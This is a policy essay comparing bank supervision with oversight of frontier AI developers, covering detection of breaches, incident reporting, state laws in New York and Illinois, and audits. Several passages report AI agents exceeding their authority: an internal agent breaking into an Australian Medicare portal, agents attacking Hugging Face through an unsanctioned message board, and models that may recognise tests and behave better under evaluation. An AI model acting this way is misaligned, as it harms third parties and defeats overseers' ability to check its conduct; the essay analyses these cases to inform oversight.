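Researchers can measure what bank supervisors achieve because governments have supervised banks for generations and the banks leave detailed records. No regulator has had legal powers over frontier AI developers for long enough to allow a similar study. Anyone who uses the banking evidence to predict how well AI standards will work is therefore relying on an argument with four premises:

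1. To enforce a standard, someone outside the firm must test the firm's claim that it complies.
2. An overseer with much less expertise than the firm cannot test such claims reliably.
3. Firms that gain from favourable reports about themselves will shade those reports.
4. Frontier AI meets these conditions: developers know far more than their overseers, and they gain from favourable reports.

If all four are true, regulators will enforce AI standards weakly unless their capacity rises. More capacity might not be enough, since a skilled regulator also needs legal powers and the will to use them.

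### Punishing harm instead of testing claims

A government could try to do without testing by letting developers release what they like and punishing those whose models do damage. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made a related point after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. He said policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws, such as those against breaking into computers (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). A prosecutor who can prove a break-in may not need to judge the company's safety tests.

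But someone has to discover the break-in and trace it to the company, and the Australian government did neither. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The portal held only aggregated figures, so no patient's records were exposed.

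Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion, which it found while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after its staff knew. It emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, where officials noticed the message the following afternoon. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

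Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to understand more of the facts, and that its response "was not good enough". He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The case is strong evidence that governments depend on developers for information, but weaker evidence that they lack expertise. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", and government security staff, who had previously had no reason to check the portal, confirmed its weakness the day after they began to look. A hundred more AI specialists in Canberra would probably not have found the intrusion without access to OpenAI's records.

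A duty to report incidents would help, and the Australian government is considering one. In 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed reporting requirements as one of three building blocks for governing frontier AI, along with processes for setting standards and ways to make developers comply with them. However, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that even the EU's reporting duty has important limits, and uses the Medicare breach as an example of what could go unreported.

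A regulator also has to check what companies report. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had found no incidents on Australian websites beyond those already public. To check that statement, an official would have to know how the company searched. OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 specialised processors to review some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, the search would cost over $180 million a year, well above the British institute's entire budget of £66 million. No existing overseer could repeat the full search, but one with the right specialists could examine the method and rerun it on a sample.

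Governments can punish some harms without first testing a safety claim, but they will still have to test claims about whether any harm occurred.

### Matching a firm or matching one test

An overseer does not have to match a whole company, because most of a developer's staff build and sell models. An outside team checking a cyber evaluation, for example, needs to match only the people who ran it. Five researchers were enough to find the gap between Volkswagen's emissions in the laboratory and on the road. Governments can also recruit people with the skills to do this work. Dean Ball, a critic of centralised AI regulation who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in 2025 that by most accounts the British and American institutes had hired capable staff.

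The second premise is therefore too broad. A more defensible version is that an overseer cannot reliably test the kinds of claim for which it has no specialists. An overseer's range of expertise then matters as much as its size.

Suppose a regulator must check claims about four kinds of risk, and a breach is equally likely in each. Its cyberattack specialists spot 80% of breaches in their area, and its generalists spot 10% in each of the other three. Its overall d, the chance that a review finds a breach, is the average, 27.5%. If doubling the cyber team raises that team's rate to 90%, the average rises only to 30%. If the regulator instead hires equally good specialists for a second area, the average rises to 45%. Even then, a developer that knows which areas the generalists cover can tell that a weak claim is least likely to be caught there.

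Specialists in separate areas can also miss a danger that appears only when someone puts their findings together, as happened when the FAA reviewed Boeing's flight-control software. A safety case is meant to help with this by requiring the developer to explain how its tests support its conclusion, so that a reviewer can look for gaps in the reasoning.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, doubt that safety cases remove the gap in expertise between regulators and developers. Knowledge of AI is concentrated in the companies, and some of it is tacit, so developers may find it hard to convey even if the law requires them to share information. Reviewers have to use judgement, so an inadequate safety case may sometimes pass. There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases work in the industries that already use them, although most practitioners think they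 do.

For some claims, the developer may be unable to do the test either. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), an opinion newsletter, quotes Anthropic's warning, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public, that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Companies list even remote risks in such documents, so the warning does not show that Anthropic has released such a model. But where nobody knows how to measure a property, even an overseer as capable as the developer could not enforce a standard for it. The overseer would need better science as well as more experts.

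### Whether developers shade their reports

A developer whose tests show that a model is below a danger threshold can release the model sooner and with fewer safeguards. If the extra safeguards would delay a release by four weeks, and the model would earn $50 million a week, a favourable test result would be worth $200 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would not deter a false report worth that much, even if the state was certain to detect it. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million, which would deter the false report if the chance of paying in full was at least one in three.

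Liability and reputation may restrain developers more than fines do. A company whose model causes serious harm can expect lawsuits and lost customers. Anthropic's warning to investors shows the effect of liability, because shareholders may sue a company that hides a known risk from them. But a general warning like this is easy to write and contains nothing a regulator can check.

Liability is also least effective for the largest harms. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so it has less reason to guard against damage that would bankrupt it many times over than against damage it could afford. Bank owners with little capital to lose have a similar reason to take too much risk. Reputation deters carelessness only if customers find out what happened, and in Australia even the owner of the website did not know.

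AI developers also differ from banks in what they gain by exaggerating risk. A bank that exaggerates the riskiness of its loans has to hold more capital and gains nothing, while a developer that says its model is dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers how capable the model is. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, noted that some people doubted the danger, though the large companies that joined Anthropic's effort to fix the weaknesses it had found took it seriously. The decision cost Anthropic sales, so it was more than a boast. Still, a developer has less incentive to understate what its models can do than a bank has to understate its borrowers' risk. Developers are probably more tempted to play down bad results about how well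 safeguards work, or how often models have escaped them, because those results have no commercial appeal.

No study has yet shown that AI developers systematically under-report risk. The Midas Project's allegations and the California lawsuit against OpenAI are untested. Delay is the best-documented failing. Cyprus Mail describes several cases in which OpenAI disclosed its agents' unauthorised activity long after it happened. But a late report is different from a falsely reassuring one. OpenAI did eventually volunteer information about Medicare that Australian officials might never have found. It also applied its cyber safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex when it was unsure whether the model needed them.

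This lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because nobody has been in a position to collect it. Researchers found the bias in German banks' risk models only when they pooled many banks' records, and favourable judgements could have produced it without anyone lying. AI evaluations leave room for similar judgements. A developer decides how many attempts a model gets at a task, which tools it may use and how hard to try to get its best performance. Each choice can lower the score without the developer saying anything false.

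### How developers differ from banks

Frontier AI most resembles banking when a developer follows its own safety framework. The developer measures the risk of its own product, and the result determines how strict its obligations are, much as a bank's internal model helps set its capital requirement. In both industries, firms pay experts more than the government does and hold nearly all the records. Several differences limit the comparison.

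The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. It suggests that a government could assess the models of so few firms itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors would. In the detection formula, k/N could then reach one, and only d would limit the chance of catching a breach.

Whether k/N is really close to one depends on what the overseer counts:

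| Item to review | Number | Share an overseer could review |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | About 5 | All |
| Model versions, if each developer updates one model every week | 260 a year | All briefly, or some in depth |
| Agent runs during training and testing | Billions | A tiny sample, unless software does the reading |

The assumption of weekly updates is not extreme, because *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) reports that developers already adjust their models almost that often. The Medicare intrusion happened in one of billions of runs, so even an overseer that carefully examined every public release would have missed it.

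Deadlines can also reduce k. The Institute for Security and Technology commented on a proposed American framework that would require the government's testing centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so a slow centre would have the same effect as no requirement.

**No record of defaults.** Researchers can compare a bank's predictions with later defaults. The harms that worry AI regulators most have, fortunately, not happened. To illustrate what a safety case might look like, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of at least one in ten million that a model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. If n years of use pass without such an event, the highest yearly probability still consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is about

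3/n.

Confirming that a model met the limit would take 30 million years of safe use, or 1.5 million years with 20 similar models in use at once. Any judgement about such a limit must therefore rest on tests and on an understanding of how models fail.

Smaller incidents are much more common. According to Information Age, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving its agents. Bank examiners use late loan payments as an early warning of serious losses, and regulators might eventually use agent incidents in the same way. But late payments show up in a bank's accounts, whereas the number of recorded agent incidents depends on how thoroughly the developer searches for them, so a developer that searches more thoroughly may appear less safe.

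Frontier AI has no agreed measure of safety. Researchers could compare two banks' estimates for the same borrower, but two AI developers test different models, often with different tests and against thresholds they chose themselves. If one developer reports that its model is safe and the other does not, an official cannot tell whether the models differ in safety or were only tested differently.

**Tests that models outgrow.** METR, the American evaluation organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. A regulator could not have used these tasks to enforce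 a limit of, say, 40 hours. It would have needed harder tasks, which take time to write and to try out on skilled people.

**Tests that models can recognise.** Some people at Volkswagen knew about the software that detected emissions tests, and regulators could eventually make them admit it. A model that learns to tell a test from ordinary use might also behave better in the test, without anyone at the developer intending it or knowing. The company's report would then be honest but wrong, and extra reviews that repeated the same test would not catch the error. METR judged that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test would score them. That is different from behaving well for an inspector, but it makes the possibility hard to dismiss. Road tests solved the problem for cars. The nearest equivalent for AI is to examine records of what models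 do in actual use, most of which are held by developers.

AI changes so quickly that a review as long as the ECB's, which took more than four years, would outlast several generations of models. Rules also go out of date quickly. Ball notes that officials wrote many legal thresholds before developers began to improve models through extensive training after the initial stage. Those thresholds would have missed some of the resulting "reasoning" models, even though these were plainly among the most advanced.

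The British and American institutes lack the legal powers that bank supervisors have. Studies of what happens when a regulator gains or loses bank examiners therefore provide little evidence about the effect of adding engineers to an institute that a developer may turn away. They are more relevant to the EU's AI Office, which has such powers but has barely begun to use them.

Apart from the small number of firms, nearly all these differences make AI developers harder to oversee than banks. The fourth premise is therefore sound about the developers' advantage in knowledge, but it is less certain that their incentives are as one-sided as a bank's.

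### The case for supervising developers

Peter Wills, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks the uncertainty is a reason to supervise developers in much the same way as banks. Supervision gives officials a lot of discretion, so in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* he recommends it only where it could achieve the purpose, no other approach could, and the purpose is important enough to justify the risks of that discretion. He thinks frontier AI qualifies because fixed rules would soon be out of date, many of the gravest risks are still speculative, and officials who wait for proof of harm may act too late.

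Under his proposal, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors would at first collect regular reports, ask questions and spread good safety practices among companies. They would intervene more forcefully only if they found a serious danger. This approach would let them learn about the technology without imposing rules they might regret.

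Supervisors could also see models that a company uses only internally, such as the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

Wills acknowledges several risks. Supervisors may grow too deferential, especially when the companies could pay them far more. They may expand their work into matters that other regulators handle better, or use their discretion arbitrarily. The confidential information they hold would attract hackers. He responds to the pay gap by arguing that government can offer people a chance to serve the public and take important decisions. That is plausible for some recruits and fits Bond and Glode's model, but banking agencies offer the same attractions and still lose many of their staff within a few years.

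Wills's comparison with other industries is less persuasive. He points out that governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power and other fields where firms know more than officials. This shows that supervision is possible under those conditions, but not that it works well. The FAA had far more experience of aircraft than any government has of frontier AI, and it still failed to understand a critical system on the 737 MAX. Wills himself says that supervisors need enough technical expertise to engage meaningfully with developers. Supervision can help a government build that expertise, but only if the government starts with people who know which questions to ask.

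A more intensive version would give each developer its own permanent team and a steady flow of information between major reviews. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank groups. At that rate, five AI developers would need between 75 and 100 supervisors. The British institute already has more technical staff than that, though it also does research. Such a system would be affordable because there are so few developers, and fees on them could pay for it.

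Assigning a dedicated team to each developer has several advantages. Companies can adjust their behaviour to suit reports whose contents they can predict, but a supervisor who can ask for anything is harder to prepare for. A team that has followed one developer for years will understand its systems and know whom to ask. It can also notice dangers that develop between scheduled reviews. Developers concentrate their safety tests around public releases, but by then they may have used a model for months, including in research on its successors.

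Officials could supervise a company continuously without reading everything. Software could monitor standard data feeds, while staff met regularly with the company and occasionally investigated one subject in depth, for example by repeating an evaluation that had produced a surprising result. They could do most of this remotely. Work that exposed a model's internal parameters would be safer at the company's offices, because the regulator would not hold a copy that someone could steal.

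A supervisory team in close contact with a developer may come to see the world as the developer does. It may also miss problems that appear only when someone compares several firms. After the 2008 crisis, bank supervisors responded to the second weakness with more reviews that covered several banks at once. An AI supervisor could do the same, but it would have only a handful of companies to compare and would need tests that all of them used.

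### The view that government will not keep up

Ball accepts much of the argument from banking but draws a different conclusion. He agrees that regulators in technical fields find it hard not to defer to firms that know more than they do. He sees this as a reason to doubt that a single government regulator can do the job, however much capacity its designers promise it.

Ball gives three practical reasons. First, nobody can oversee AI well without using it, and government agencies adopt new technology late. Second, legislators may not pay for the work even when they support it. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. Both parties in Congress have often backed the controls, but the bureau lacks the money to enforce them properly and relies on outdated computer systems. Third, companies will hesitate to share sensitive information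 with an agency that might use it against them.

Ball also worries that people outside the AI industry whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers, could lobby a central regulator to hold the technology back. In 2026 he added that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one licensing body. He still favours transparency rules, money for the American testing centre, and independent private organisations that check developers' claims.

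Ball has since announced that he is joining OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He now has an interest in how governments regulate the company, but he published these arguments before the announcement, and they deserve an answer on their merits.

The argument about money is well supported in the United States, where the testing centre has a small budget, but weaker in Britain, which spends several times as much on a comparable body. The British institute also builds its own simulated networks for testing models, which counts against the idea that governments always adopt technology late. Breadth is a more serious problem, because a regulator can add specialists for each known kind of risk but will be slow to recognise a kind that nobody has thought of. Private organisations would have the same difficulty, and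 if developers chose and paid them, they would also have the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits.

Government can also act quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ball complained in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that a testing programme the government called voluntary had become a licensing regime in practice. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency instead, because such decisions are less transparent and less stable than ordinary regulation.

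These events show that a government with enough power can stop a release almost at once, but not that it can tell which releases to stop. Without a public standard or published test results, outsiders cannot judge whether officials were right to impose the restrictions or to lift them.

Ball has also defended slowness on principle. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the public should have an impulse first and government should then respond. That is a reasonable view of how legislators should make rules. But the public can react only to what it knows about, and for almost three months neither Australians nor their government knew there was anything to react to.

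### Which findings carry over

The banking evidence is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting how often it will.

| Finding from banking | Does it apply to frontier AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors without the right skills miss dangers even with full access | Yes | Reviews of AI models require at least as much specialist judgement |
| Agencies lose staff to industry when the industry is booming | Yes | AI developers compete for the same few experts |
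| Firms understate risk when their own estimates set the rules | In part | Developers have a similar motive, but can also profit from a reputation for powerful models |
| Comparing firms reveals errors that separate reviews miss | In part | There are few developers and they lack common tests |
| Losing most supervisors leads firms to take more risk | In part | It applies to regulators with legal powers, not to institutes that work by consent |
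| A simple limit reduces the damage from a misleading risk model | In part | A cap on computing power is easier to check than a safety claim, but its link to danger changes |
| Supervisors can foresee most failures | No | They learned from many earlier bank failures, and AI has no comparable record |
| The measured size of any effect | No | The firms, rules and harms are too different |

A simple limit, such as a cap on computing power, calls for more caution in frontier AI than the popularity of simple limits in banking suggests. A euro of capital absorbs a euro of losses whatever the bank's model predicts, so a leverage ratio protects depositors even when supervisors misunderstand the loans. Computing power has no fixed relationship with harm. If developers learn to get more dangerous capabilities from the same amount of computing, a cap that was cautious one year could be too loose the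 next.

The size of the effects matters for setting a budget, but the AI Office cannot use Kandrac and Schlusche's estimate of extra thrift failures to work out how many engineers to hire. That number depends on how long it takes to test a frontier model properly, and nobody yet has enough experience with these models to know.

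## Proposals for strengthening AI oversight and the evidence for them

New York began to staff an AI oversight office in September 2026, although nobody knew how many engineers it would need. The office is one of eight proposals for narrowing the gap between frontier developers and the officials who oversee them. Two are now law in an American state, and two are promises by the developers. The table shows whether each proposal could raise the number of items someone reviews (k) or the chance that a review finds a breach (d) in the detection formula, p = (k/N) × d.

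| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it could raise |
|---|---|---|
| Public office paid for by developers | Law in New York from January 2027 | k, and d if it hires specialists |
| Required independent audits | Law in Illinois, with audits from 2028 | k, and d if auditors are skilled and honest |
| Evaluators embedded in companies | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI | d |
| External auditors under the White House accord | Pledged by six companies | k |
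| Private regulators that compete for clients | Proposed | Both, or neither if they compete on leniency |
| Special pay and secondments | Special pay in use at the British institute | d |
| Testing shared among national institutes | Tried by agreement | Both |
| AI tools for supervisors | In use at some financial authorities | k |

### New York's office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act places an AI office in the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), the bill that gave the law its present form, puts the heaviest duties on developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Every three months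 they must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Few other laws let officials learn anything about such models before their release.

Before the text was final, the law firm Jones Walker expected the department to examine AI developers as intensively as it examines financial firms. The final Act gives the office no power to inspect a developer or test its models, and doesn't require an audit. The office can add reporting requirements and pass what it receives to the Attorney General, who can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Ten violations would cost a developer at most $28 million, far less than a favourable test result might be worth.

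Because every large developer has to file, the office can review every filing and should have little trouble spotting a missing report. But a summary of a risk assessment is the developer's own account of its tests, and the Act gives the office no means to repeat them.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Unless a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, an incident must involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 people being killed or seriously hurt, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody and exposed only aggregated figures, so a developer would probably not have to tell New York about a similar one.

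The office's first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that he will be deputy director and oversee the Act's introduction. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, department staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the introduction in September, and more full-time colleagues were due to join in the following weeks and months. The state had not said how large the office would be. It budgeted $10.4 million for the work, including computer systems, according to the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. That is about as much as the federal testing centre receives in a year.

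Two other bodies may supply some of the missing expertise. The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The state has also opened a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the office review developers' frameworks. Its engineers could raise d considerably if developers let them test unreleased models, which the Act does not require.

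Developers must pay for the office in proportional shares. If five companies split the $10.4 million equally, each would owe about $2.1 million, or 0.4% of the revenue of the smallest company that could qualify. A developer that doesn't pay may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. It also can't take its fee to a more lenient office, whereas a private auditor's client can switch to a more lenient auditor. Fees also allow a budget to grow with the industry, as the American nuclear regulator's can. But New York's fees cover the cost of administering the Act, so they are unlikely to pay for a testing laboratory unless legislators add testing to the office's duties.

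Opponents object to both the number of state laws and the discretion they give officials. A White House official told Newsday that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would harm American innovation, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The laws do impose different duties; for example, New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A developer can meet both deadlines by meeting the shorter one, and New York's office may accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule if one is adopted. Separate forms, fees and audits would still add to the cost.

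Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* criticised an earlier version of the bill for giving the Attorney General and state agencies too much authority at the expense of the legislature. The final Act is milder, but the office can still write new reporting rules without a legislative vote. Some discretion is hard to avoid when the technology changes faster than statutes, and it is less dangerous in an office that can only ask for documents than in one that can stop a company's work.

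### A stronger version of the Act

At the end of October 2026, two New York legislators proposed to give the office much more power. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes their bill, which would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, says the examiners should have the same technical background as the companies' own researchers. Such examiners would directly address the weakness in the existing Act by raising d for claims that the office can currently only read.

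The bill would also let the office limit the computing power that a developer uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Officials can measure computing power more easily than danger. But deciding whether a limit is necessary takes judgement, and an office without good examiners would have to rely on the developer's evidence. The critics' worry about discretion is much stronger here, since a mistaken limit could stop valuable work and a timid office might never use the power.

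The bill would require developers to report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, and to report any significant rise in a model's risk within 72 hours. It covers companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, including those with no product on sale. The existing threshold is based on revenue, so it exempts those companies as well as small firms. The spending threshold would still exempt nearly every start-up.

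### Audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than New York in checking developers' claims. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the state House 110 to 0 with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the governor signed it in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls it the first American law to require yearly independent compliance audits of large frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the audit requirement with laws that rely on documents developers write about themselves. The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework.

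The audit requirement takes effect in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports start at the same time, while the ban on false statements and the duty to register start in January 2027. The first audit results will therefore describe models at least a year newer than any on sale when the governor signed the law.

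Under the Illinois law, the developer hires and pays the auditor, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Latham & Watkins report that the auditor must show competence, may have no financial interest in the developer and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules stop a developer from paying openly for a good report, but it can still choose a different firm the next year. Gujarat removed this conflict of interest for its pollution auditors by assigning them at random and paying them from a central pool.

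A small market makes the conflict worse. With about five large developers, an auditor that loses one client loses about a fifth of the possible business. Illinois could copy Gujarat without a new source of money. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that developers already have to pay proportional fees towards administering the law. The state would have to choose the auditors itself and raise the fees to cover the audits.

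The scope of the audit matters as much as who pays for it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the audit covers compliance with the law's framework requirements, and that the report must address whether the developer substantially complied. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could have established which safeguards were in place before release, which the Midas Project could not do from outside. But the auditor would have had no better way than OpenAI to assess the model's long-range autonomy.

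TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, raised this problem while the bill was in committee. It objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, replied that specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work. Both have a point. An accounting firm can confirm that a test took place, that the right manager approved the result and that nobody changed the threshold afterwards, but far fewer people can judge whether the test could have found a dangerous capability.

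Auditors are entitled to all the material they reasonably need, including text the developer removed from its public documents. The developer may impose security and confidentiality protocols, which is sensible for information that could help someone steal a model or build a weapon. But it could also use these protocols to slow an unwelcome inquiry, for instance by letting auditors read a large archive only on its premises.

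Lawyers disagree about whether the state will see full audit reports. The National Law Review article says that they go to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to unredacted reports, although the developer must keep them for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. If DLA Piper is right, officials may have to judge an auditor's work from a report that the developer has redacted. They would find it hard to tell a careful audit from a careless one, and the threat of a recheck, which helped to keep Gujarat's auditors honest, would be weak.

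AB 1405, a more modest proposal introduced in the California legislature in 2025, would set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would help developers and regulators find out whether others have complained about an auditor. It would not require anyone to commission an audit, and developers would still choose and pay their auditors.

### Evaluators inside the companies

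Embedded evaluators work inside a company for long periods and can see tests as they happen, whereas an auditor who comes once a year depends on records that somebody chose to keep. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluation in the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

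The argument for embedding is mainly about d. Snyder told Fox-Sowell that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had limited access to company information and only a few days to work. An evaluator already inside OpenAI would have known whom to ask and where the logs were, and might have noticed the unsanctioned message board while the agents were still using it. An inspector on Boeing's factory floor during the repair could have seen that the door-plug bolts were missing.

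Embedding an evaluator also reduces one security risk. The evaluator can work on the company's machines, so no second organisation has to store a copy of the model or the company's most sensitive records.

Experience in nuclear power gives some reason for caution about placing evaluators inside AI companies. Resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant missed years of corrosion, even though they were public officials with a regulator's support and a fixed date for moving to another plant. An AI company that invites evaluators voluntarily can decide what they see, how long they stay and whom they may tell.

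The last of these terms could decide whether the arrangement helps a regulator at all. Let e be the share of breaches that an evaluator notices and t the share of those that the evaluator may tell the regulator about. The regulator then learns of

e × t

of all breaches. Suppose an embedded evaluator notices 60% but can pass on only a quarter of them under a confidentiality agreement. The regulator learns of 15%. An outsider who notices just 20% and is free to report everything is more useful to it. The evaluator's other findings may still lead the company to fix problems, as Boeing's designees sometimes did, but nobody outside would know which ones it had left alone.

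A government could make the pledges binding without employing the evaluators itself. It could require developers to give evaluators access for a minimum period, forbid developers from dismissing them over unfavourable findings, and let evaluators report serious dangers directly to a regulator. Rotating evaluators between companies would limit the risk that they adopt their hosts' views, and would let them make the kind of comparisons that bank supervisors found so useful. Developers would object, with some reason, that evaluators who had worked at rival companies would carry trade secrets between them.

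### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a broader accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

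A national promise by companies reaches the main American developers at once and avoids the conflicts that separate state laws can create. Companies can also start before legislators agree on a text, whereas the first audits in Illinois will not happen until 2028. The auditor can report to a board committee instead of the managers whose work is under review, so those managers might be less able to suppress unwelcome findings.

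The accord has no penalty for a company that hires an undemanding auditor or does nothing. In the deterrence condition, F is therefore only the damage to the company's reputation, and customers can't react to an audit they never read. The Gujarat experiment suggests that audits are unreliable when the audited firm picks the auditor, even where a law requires the audit and a court backs the requirement. A voluntary system could do better if companies feared that a public failure would bring stricter rules, but the accord doesn't create that fear by itself.

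State law may give the promise a little force. New York will penalise a large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that announced a clean external audit when the auditor had raised serious objections could therefore be fined, though it would be less likely to be fined if it said nothing about the audit.

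### Private regulators that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would rely on private expertise much more heavily. Their *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes a system with four parts:

1. The government decides which outcomes AI developers must achieve, such as a limit on a particular kind of harm.
2. Private companies develop ways to achieve those outcomes and apply for a licence to act as regulators.
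3. Each developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

The plan is meant to solve the problem of pay. A private regulator can match a developer's salaries because its clients cover the cost, and it can earn more by inventing a cheaper or more accurate test. A public agency has little money to match those salaries and weak incentives to invent such tests. Competition might also suit a field where nobody yet knows the best method, since regulators could try several approaches at the same time.

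Dean Ball's 2025 framework for private governance has a similar structure but lets developers opt in. Developers certified by a licensed body would receive protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. An early version of California's SB 813 offered a comparable legal defence to developers whose models a designated private organisation had certified. This protection gives developers a reason to take part, but it also lowers the penalty for some harms, so deterrence weakens unless certification raises the chance of catching a breach by at least as much.

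The main danger is that private regulators will compete on leniency, because a developer that can choose its regulator may prefer the one that causes the least trouble. In banking, for example, the mortgage lender Countrywide gave up its national bank charter in 2007 and moved to the lenient Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide may have had other reasons to move, so the case illustrates the danger but doesn't show how large it is.

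The threat of losing a licence could restrain the private regulators, and the condition is the same as for any other firm. Suppose a lenient regulator attracts two extra clients, each worth $10 million a year, and its licence is worth $100 million. Leniency stops paying only if the government would detect it, and withdraw the licence, with a probability of at least

$20 million / $100 million = 20%.

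That calculation covers a single year. If the leniency went unnoticed for three years, the gain would be $60 million and the required probability would be 60%. To reach either probability, the government needs staff who can tell a lenient evaluation from a strict one, which is close to the expertise it hoped to buy from the market. It would need fewer such staff, since it would check a handful of regulators instead of every model.

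The threat of withdrawal would also have to be credible. If only two private regulators could evaluate frontier models, closing one would leave its clients with a single alternative, so officials might hesitate, as American bank examiners once did to close a small town's only bank. Because catastrophes are rare, a lenient regulator could also have the same clean record as a strict one for many years.

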